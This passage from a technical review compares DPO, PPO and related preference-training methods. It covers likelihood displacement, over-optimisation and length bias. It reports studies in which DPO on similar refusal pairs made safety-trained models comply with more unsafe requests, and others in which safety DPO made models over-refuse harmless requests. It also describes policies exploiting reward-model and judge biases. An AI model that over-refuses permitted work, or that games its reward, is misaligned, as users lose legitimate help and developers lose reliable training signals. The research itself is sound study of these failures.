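*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from NVIDIA, compared the methods on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers trained it with three versions of DPO, with PPO, and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). Like GRPO, RLOO compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, and this experiment used four answers per prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cites the experiment as showing that RLOO did substantially better than PPO and DPO.

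However, the two methods didn't have quite the same data. The reward model learned from people's numerical ratings of helpfulness before learning from their preferences, while DPO had only the preferences. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from the extra human feedback. The 2025 project used RLOO to raise Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, but it relied on the earlier comparison and didn't run DPO again.

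*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) includes DPO and PPO scores for three smaller, more recent models. The scores cover the same eight categories as MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades answers out of 10. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Model | Maths | Reasoning | Coding | Writing | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | +0.45 | +0.55 | −0.35 | +0.80 | +0.24 |
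| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.85 | −0.45 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.10 | +0.45 | −0.35 | −0.55 | −0.02 |

The 2024 pattern didn't reappear. DPO was slightly ahead in coding on all three models, but the leader in the other categories varied by model. GRPO's overall scores were within 0.1 of DPO's on SmolLM and Llama. But these scores are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. MT-Bench has only ten two-part questions per category, so a difference of 0.35 amounts to 7 points spread over 20 grades. On SmolLM, both DPO and GRPO also scored below the model they started from, so there was hardly any benefit from training on which the methods could differ.

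Results from specialised systems tend to favour reinforcement learning, but again the comparisons are not clean tests. In *Rank-GRPO* (2025), a version of GRPO beat several versions of DPO at recommending items in conversation, but the task required a ranked list, which the researchers note DPO and one of its variants were not designed for. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports that GRPO beat a combination of supervised training and DPO by 0.0021 on its search measure, but cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference loss.

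PPO's advantage in coding is well supported for Llama-2-era models but uncertain for current ones. The newer comparisons don't confirm the 2024 results, but they are too small or too loosely matched to overturn them.

### Biases of model judges

Many of these comparisons use a language model to judge the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 60% of Xu and colleagues' dialogue comparisons. If a tie counts as a third possible verdict, chance would produce about 35% agreement, so GPT-4's judgments are informative but noisy. Noise mostly hides real differences, but a biased judge can also create differences that people wouldn't see.

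Bias from answer order is the easiest to control. Xu and colleagues recorded a tie whenever GPT-4's verdict changed with the order, which made their test less sensitive but didn't favour either method.

A preference that the judge shares with the training labels is harder to remove. For example, *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares NVIDIA's reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. NVIDIA's model was at most 2.2 points behind on test questions with human labels, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on questions where GPT-4 had supplied the correct answer. Much of Skywork's apparent lead may come only from being better at predicting GPT-4's judgements.

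In Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also judged AlpacaEval. Part of the resulting bias should cancel out because DPO and PPO both learned from those labels, but some will remain if one method optimizes more strongly for GPT-4's preferences. When the researchers weakened PPO's KL penalty, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose to its highest level while its maths accuracy fell.

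The average score for instruction following can also mislead, because it combines tests on which the two methods ranked differently. Across the five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1, yet its average lead in the category was only 0.1. The third test is IFEval, in which a program checks requirements such as a minimum number of words. These averages imply that PPO scored at least about 3 points lower than DPO on IFEval.

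Reward models can also give biased scores. On dialogue, DPO's improvement over the SFT model was only 42% of PPO's when measured by the OpenAssistant score. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4 compared each policy with the SFT model, with DPO winning 53 of 100 comparisons and PPO winning 58. PPO trains against a reward model, so an evaluator with similar biases from similar data could overstate PPO's lead. The safety results depend on the same general kind of evaluator, but hidden tests determined the programming results.

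The choice of benchmark can also affect when a developer stops training. Ivison and colleagues continued their best PPO run for three passes through the prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving to the end, but its GSM8K score peaked after one pass and its IFEval score after half a pass.

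## Why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

In some of the 2024 comparisons, a model was worse at a task after DPO than before it. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less probable and other answers become more probable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero.

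### How both probabilities fall while the loss improves

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log probability of −50 and the rejected one −52, and training lowers them to −55 and −75. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.3. The chosen answer's reward is 1.8 higher, so the loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.15, even though the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log probability had risen by 5 and the rejected one's had fallen by 13. Lambert uses a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model to illustrate how the gap can widen while the chosen answer's log probability drifts down.

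This may seem odd, because every DPO step pushes the chosen answer up. But the two answers share the same parameters, so pushing the rejected answer down also affects the chosen one. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest. For a single pair, a small step moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$, and the chosen answer's log probability changes in proportion to

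$$\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

The first term is the direct effect of pushing the chosen answer up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. If $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected answer's by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the gap between them widens because the rejected answer's falls further.

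An answer with a log probability of −50 has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so making it even less likely frees almost no probability for other answers. In practice, the same update's effect on all the other answers the model might give matters more.

### Training on one-word answers

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement, a fall in the preferred answer's probability, benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see which occurs, they tested DPO in its simplest case, where each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was a single token such as "Yes" or "Never". After a short SFT stage, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt with one preference pair, then repeated this with up to ten prompts per pair of words.

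The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
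| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The size of the fall in the preferred answer's probability is a poor measure of the harm. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but the lost probability went to variants with the same meaning, such as lower-case "yes". The harm occurred when the chosen and rejected words were similar in meaning. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

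DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even without the causes that earlier papers proposed: limited model capacity, competition between many training examples, answers of many tokens, or the SFT stage. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the effect when trained on one example with one-token answers, and models that skipped SFT showed it too. Razin and colleagues also excluded runs in which the loss ever rose, so unstable training doesn't explain the results. IPO gave similar results.

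### Why similar answers cause the problem

A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that token. If $W_z$ is the vector for token $z$, Razin and colleagues show that, for any token outside the pair, the log probability changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

plus an amount that is the same for all those tokens. Here $W_c$ and $W_r$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever the two have in common, and if they are near-synonyms, that includes most of their meaning.

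Suppose a model places "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2 on a single scale. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" gives a difference of −1 − (−2) = 1, so DPO moves the internal state in the positive direction, towards "Yes". A move of one unit raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2. If their probabilities were 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", they become about 53%, 46% and 1%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown, as the loss requires, but "No" has become less likely, and the probability that both words lost has gone to "Yes".

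DPO also changes the stored vectors, which favours the chosen word, so in a real model that word can become either more or less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting, the chosen word never becomes less likely if the internal state stays fixed.

Other pairs in the dataset can make displacement worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO step on an isolated pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and of answers similar in meaning to it, and lowered the probability of the rejected answer. The researchers suggest that such spillover between similar answers can make chosen answers less likely when a model trains on many pairs. In Razin and colleagues' theory, additional pairs can also have this effect, even if no answer is chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

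### Training that made models refuse less

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to raise their refusal rate. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it was the preferred answer. If both were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

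After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. Gemma refused before DPO but complied afterwards when asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, a prompt that *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also discusses. The training rewarded only refusal and, within ties, the reward model's preference, so no competing aim explains the change. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

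For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair resembles training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". It makes the rejected refusal less likely, but also lowers the probability of other refusals, including the chosen one.

### The CHES score and filtering

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it predicts a token. Let $h^c_k$ be the state before the $k$th token of the chosen answer and $h^r_k$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

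$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h^c_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_k h^r_k\Big) - \Big\|\sum_k h^c_k\Big\|^2$$

Suppose the chosen answer's sum has length 10 and the rejected answer's has length 12. If the cosine between them is 0.95, the CHES score is 114 − 100 = 14. If the cosine is 0.5, the score is 60 − 100 = −40. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula resembles the earlier expression for one DPO step with its sign reversed, but computing it requires only a forward pass, not gradients. The score is an approximation because the exact expression gives each product of two states its own coefficient, while CHES sets them all to 1. On average, a little over 69% of the actual coefficients were positive.

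The researchers tested the score on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, by training on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. For every model, the higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits separating the two answers, a measure suggested in an earlier paper, didn't predict the falls.

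The basic score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so for filtering, Razin and colleagues used a version that averages the states instead of adding them up. They kept only the 5% of SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the rate fell again.

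Filtering therefore discarded at least 85% of the data. Most low-scoring pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer, so a developer might get much of the benefit by simply keeping only pairs of that kind. Xu and colleagues used a similar rule in the filtering that made DPO safest on SafeRLHF, though they weren't testing for displacement. Training only on pairs with two compliant answers also reduced refusals, as training on pairs of refusals did.

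### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, based on how a model turns scores into probabilities. When training pushes one token down, every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these tokens therefore gains most, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the others can become less likely.

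The table compares two steps of the same size on four possible tokens. One pushes down D, an unlikely token, and the other pushes down A, the most likely one.

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing D down lowered its probability by less than one percentage point, but it cut B's by more than half and raised A's by nearly six points. This is harmful if B belongs to an answer that people preferred. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the model is already confident and the rejected token is very unlikely. They argue that this is common in offline DPO, where another model or a person often wrote the rejected answer. In their experiments, every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, and the decline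 was worse after longer SFT. They suggest that the lost probability moves to the model's most likely continuation at each step, which may be why models trained with DPO sometimes repeat phrases.

Razin and colleagues object that this account leaves out half of the update, because DPO also pushes the chosen token up. In the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, the two pushes together can't make the chosen token less likely. If B is chosen and D rejected, B's score rises, D's falls, and the scores of A and C don't change. Displacement therefore requires another cause, such as changes in the model's internal states. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated with both pushes and long answers. In a long answer, the chosen and rejected tokens often follow different text, so pushing the chosen token up may not cancel the squeezing caused by pushing the rejected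 one down.

Later papers often treat the two ideas as one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the terms interchangeably and traces the problem to training updates on rejected answers in directions where the loss curves steeply. For models that handle both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. This explanation and the finding that similar pairs are dangerous can both be true. A very similar rejected answer lowers the chosen answer's probability along with its own, while a very unlikely one squeezes probability towards whatever the model already favours.

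### Testing the remedies

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the chosen answer extra weight whenever its probability falls below its starting value. In the opening example, the chosen answer's log ratio was −5 and the rejected one's was −23. If the extra weight multiplies the −5 by 6, the difference in implicit reward becomes 0.1 × (−30 + 23) = −0.7. The loss then rises from 0.69 to 1.10 instead of falling to 0.15 as it does under DPO, so minimizing the loss discourages this outcome.

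A simpler remedy is to add an SFT term, the negative log probability of the chosen answer multiplied by a coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1, the fall from −50 to −55 adds 0.5 to the loss, which nearly cancels the 0.54 reduction from DPO. Razin and colleagues prove that both changes push the chosen answer's probability upwards. In their SORRY-Bench experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but left the pairs that caused it in the data. Filtering out those pairs raised the refusal rate more.

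On-policy pairs should reduce squeezing, because a rejected answer that the model wrote itself is usually fairly likely, as the last column of the table above shows. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason on-policy DPO works better. However, the pairs that made Gemma and Llama refuse less were also on-policy at the start of training. A model that refuses most unsafe requests will usually write two refusals, so sampling from it produces the similar pairs that CHES identifies as harmful. A developer can address both squeezing and similarity by sampling more answers per prompt and pairing ones that clearly differ, as Swamy and colleagues did with summaries. A separate SORRY-Bench run avoided displacement without on-policy data. In that run, DPO on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models raised the chosen answers' probability and caused no loss of refusals.

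More recent proposals mostly limit how strongly training lowers the rejected answer's probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to soften this effect. *ACPO* (2026) directs most of the change to the rejected answer. In its tests on models that handle images and text, the chosen answers' implicit reward rose at first under standard DPO, then fell markedly after step 1,000. Under ACPO, it levelled off and stayed high. In both papers, the researchers tested their own methods, and a steady probability for the chosen answers doesn't by itself show that the model's answers are better.

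### Safety training in 2026

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, studied displacement across eight families of open models. They trained the models first on general instructions and then on safety preferences from PKU-Safe-RLHF. Models trained with DPO or SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, were among the best at resisting harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers on general tests. IPO avoided most of these drawbacks but improved safety only slightly. In a Gemma-2 run, the likelihood of the chosen answers fell sharply under both DPO and SafeDPO.

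The models in this study became too cautious, while those in the SORRY-Bench experiment became too compliant. The preference pairs may explain the difference. Lowering the probability of one of two refusals makes refusing less likely in general, whereas lowering the probability of harmful answers can make refusals more likely, even for harmless requests. A developer who tests only whether a model resists harmful prompts would miss these unnecessary refusals.

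Cherednichenko and Klypa propose Suan, a method that penalises each answer separately for moving away from the reference model in either direction. It can therefore penalise a fall that leaves DPO's loss unaffected, such as an equal drop in both log probabilities. They report that Suan came close to DPO on safety without the extra refusals or the loss of quality. However, they tuned Suan's settings and ran the other methods with published defaults, and DPO's settings mattered in their tests. With beta at 0.01, DPO's output on Llama 3.1 degenerated. They also didn't isolate displacement as the cause of the over-refusal.

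### When a fall is harmless

The RLHF objective can require a chosen answer to become less likely. In the three-answer example used to derive DPO, people would usually prefer B to C, yet the optimal policy lowers B from 30% to 17% because A is better than both. A chosen answer was only preferred to one other answer, so its probability should fall if that probability moves to better answers.

SFT on the chosen answers also makes some decline likely. Suppose the resulting reference model matches their distribution exactly, with 70% of one kind and 30% of another. If DPO shifts the model to 80% and 20%, the chosen answers' average log probability falls by about 0.03. Any other shift lowers it too, because the average fall equals a KL divergence, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites a similar argument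 for the claim that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. A real SFT model matches the data only roughly, so the fall isn't inevitable, as the rise in UltraFeedback's lowest-scoring group shows.

Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general chat, where DPO has worked well and many answers are acceptable. In maths, few answers are correct, so any probability a correct solution loses will nearly always go to a wrong one. The researchers suggest this may explain earlier reports of DPO lowering scores on maths and reasoning tests. A fall in the chosen answers' log probability is therefore a useful warning sign, but a developer also has to sample from the model to see which answers have become more common.

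### Whether reinforcement learning has the same problem

PPO and GRPO don't train on fixed pairs, but they also lower the probability of answers with negative advantages. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) includes GRPO among the methods that use such negative gradients. As in DPO, lowering the probability of a wrong solution can also lower that of a correct one if the two share most of their steps.

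Online training has two safeguards that offline DPO lacks. First, the answers it pushes down come from a recent copy of the policy, so they tend to be likely ones, and pushing down likely answers causes less squeezing. Second, if probability moves to bad answers, the policy starts to generate them, and later updates can make them less likely again, provided the reward model gives them low scores.

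*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared the direction of training updates with where training ended. In DPO, the negative updates, which make rejected answers less likely, helped steer the model later in training, at least for endpoints outside its usual range of answers. In PPO, the negative updates had no stable steering effect and mainly offset the positive ones. This suggests that negative updates play a different role in the two methods, but the comparison concerns the direction of updates, so it doesn't establish whether PPO makes good answers less likely.

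## Over-optimisation, answer length and unfamiliar inputs

In classical RLHF, the policy can exploit its reward model's errors. DPO trains no separate reward model, but experiments in 2024 found that the quality of DPO-trained models also rises and then falls. Rafailov and colleagues had left this question open in 2023, when they wondered whether over-optimisation explained a slight decline in one of their own results.

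### Over-optimisation in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of beta, which correspond to different KL budgets (limits on KL divergence). They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset, after one pass through the data and at four earlier points.

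For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with the largest KL budgets peaked after only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from its reference model and its win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less affected. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than the other two losses, and at the largest size it hardly over-optimised.

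The results also fit the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for classical RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With $b$ positive, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The fit doesn't prove that the two methods fail for the same reason, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted the data about as well.

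The decline was hard to predict from the usual training measures. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate. The probability of the chosen answers wasn't a simple guide either, because as it fell, the win rate first improved and then got worse. A developer therefore has to judge sampled answers during training to know when to stop.

The study included no PPO runs, so it can't show which method over-optimises more. The closest evidence is Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training. Performance eventually fell with both, but online training reached a higher peak. The problem also persists on newer models. In 2026, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that Llama 3.1 produced degenerate output when trained using DPO with beta at 0.01.

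### How DPO exploits errors without a reward model

PPO finds a reward model's errors by trial. When the policy writes an answer that the reward model overrates, the update makes similar answers more likely. DPO involves no such search because its policy is already the best one for its own implicit reward, so any error in that reward is also an error in the policy.

A small beta can turn a slight bias in the preference data into a large change in behaviour. Suppose DPO learns from the preference pairs to add 0.01 of reward for each extra token, although length has no real value. An answer that is 50 tokens longer then gets 0.5 of undeserved reward. With beta at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by $e^5$, or about 148. With beta at 0.5, it multiplies them by only 2.7.

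Errors can also come from answers missing from the preference pairs. In Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, the DPO loss was just as low when most of the probability went to an answer that nobody had judged. Disagreement between people can also let probability move to unjudged answers. If each answer in a pair is preferred once and the reference model gives both the same probability, any policy that makes them equally likely minimises the loss, however small their probabilities are.

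Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this failure in a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They trained it on a single preferred sequence, then on one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences in the pair less likely and shifted substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

### The chi-squared remedy

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, while chi-squared divergence in effect averages the ratio itself. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is 6.9 and the ratio is 1,000.

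Their method, χPO, uses both penalties. It keeps the form of DPO's loss but changes the implicit reward from $\beta \log \rho$ to

$$\beta\,(\rho + \log \rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The method also caps the difference between two implicit rewards. It must keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's optimal probability to exactly zero, which invalidates the derivation of DPO.

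If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows why this matters. A developer has ten preference pairs, whose answers come from the reference model. Answers B and C are rare, and there is a 12% chance that neither appears in any pair. The data then can't show which of them is good, and training may get them the wrong way round. With beta at 0.1, the two methods would produce these policies:

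| Answer | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| B | 5% | 1 | 0 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 | Under 0.1% | 1.6% |

The reference model's average true reward is 0.30. DPO lowers it to 0.03, while χPO raises it to 0.36 despite learning the same mistaken reward. DPO also makes every answer in the dataset less likely, so over-optimisation can itself cause likelihood displacement. Raising beta to 0.5 would raise DPO's average to about 0.33. But as the dataset grows and B and C become rarer, no value of beta lets DPO do as well as χPO.

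The guarantee for χPO depends on how well the data cover a policy $\pi^*$ that the developer would like to match. The measure, $C(\pi^*)$, is the average ratio from Song and colleagues' coverage condition, with the reference model as the source of the answers. In the example, $C$ is 2 for a policy that always gives answer A and 20 for one that always gives B. With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable beta, χPO's average true reward falls short of $\pi^*$'s by at most a constant times

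$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*) \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $V$ is a limit on differences in implicit reward. The formula includes the coverage of $\pi^*$ but not that of every other policy, as DPO's guarantee does. χPO can therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, but the theorem doesn't promise that it will find a good answer the data almost never contain.

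The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the best policy under the new penalty. The factor $e^{2R}$ also grows quickly, from about 7 when $R$ is 1 to about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can have a guarantee depending only on the coverage of the best policy.

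They don't attribute over-optimisation to DPO's lack of a reward model. They cite a result for simplified policies in which PPO has the same coverage problem as DPO, although Song and colleagues' analysis was more favourable to PPO. The chi-squared penalty also works in classical RLHF, with a similar guarantee. Adding an SFT term to DPO, a common remedy for displacement, doesn't provide that guarantee for general networks.

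The experiments used Pythia-1B and Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. The table shows average win rates against a baseline over three runs.

| Beta | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much less sensitive to a small beta or long training. But it still declined after four passes at the larger beta, and the best results of the two methods were too close to separate. The same beta also means a stronger penalty in χPO, so some of its advantage at each setting is unsurprising. Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

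### Why DPO lengthens answers

Length is the best-known bias that DPO can exploit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on two sets of human preferences. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 for Reddit summaries. Although the chosen answers were only 5 to 8% longer, models trained with DPO gave answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller beta made them longer still.

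DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. DPO therefore wasn't simply copying the preference for length. The bias appeared mainly on answers unlike those in training, much as a reward model's errors do in RLHF.

The form of DPO's loss may contribute to longer answers. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small gain on each token adds up to more in a longer answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

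Park and colleagues instead subtract $\alpha$ times the answer's length from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat DPO's derivation. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r) + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The new term lets length explain part of a human choice, so the policy doesn't have to learn that part. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 in the gradient instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62.

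At the same average length, models trained with this loss had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models with a large beta. When lengths were not matched, the penalty made no significant difference to win rates. GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, judged the comparisons.

On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. DPO with a length penalty kept improving over two passes. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO's early peak comes from length and the judge's bias towards longer answers. But in the 2024 over-optimisation study, the same penalty didn't stop the quality of summaries from falling and may have made the fall worse. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO can exploit. The smallest model in that study relied on length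 much more than the larger ones.

### SimPO's length-normalised loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the average log probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

DPO adds up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens and compares the total with the reference model's. SimPO divides the total by the answer's length and uses no reference model. It also sets a target margin, $\gamma$, by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

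Suppose a chosen answer of 200 tokens has a log probability of −100, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has one of −60. The chosen answer's total is 40 lower, but its average per token is higher, at −0.5 against −0.6. SimPO multiplies these averages by beta, so with beta at 2 the chosen answer leads by 0.2. If the target margin $\gamma$ is 1, this lead is too small, and the loss keeps pushing the averages strongly apart.

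The average log probability is also closer to what guides the model when it generates text. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen answer had a lower average log probability than the rejected one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes this mismatch as common in DPO.

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and compared them on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows length-corrected win rates, including those for Park and colleagues' loss.

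| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length penalty | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 35.6% | 44.7% |

SimPO scored 4 to 6 points higher than DPO, while the length penalty alone made little difference. IPO scored below DPO every time, so resistance to over-optimisation doesn't guarantee better answers.

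Dividing by length is essential to SimPO. Without it, the score in the table's first row fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. DPO is less vulnerable because the reference model also gives longer answers lower probabilities, which partly offsets the effect. DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's. DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, both methods made answers 3 to 4% shorter than the starting model's, but SimPO made Gemma 2 9B's answers 17% longer.

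SimPO has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with careful tuning, but warn that the model could in principle reach a low loss yet still degenerate.

### Length bias in classical RLHF

Classical RLHF also lengthens answers. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues that traced this to a preference for length in the training data. As with DPO, the increase was much larger than the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. Developers can correct for length in the reward model, which is similar to the remedies for DPO.

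The evidence doesn't show whether DPO or PPO has the stronger bias towards long answers, because neither Park and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues ran PPO. The bias can also be towards short answers. In Meta's 2025 study, unstable online DPO runs on maths collapsed into very short answers.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiments, DPO's policy gave better answers than PPO's on news articles after both had trained on Reddit posts. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) instead tested how accurately each method's reward ranked better answers above worse ones, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*.

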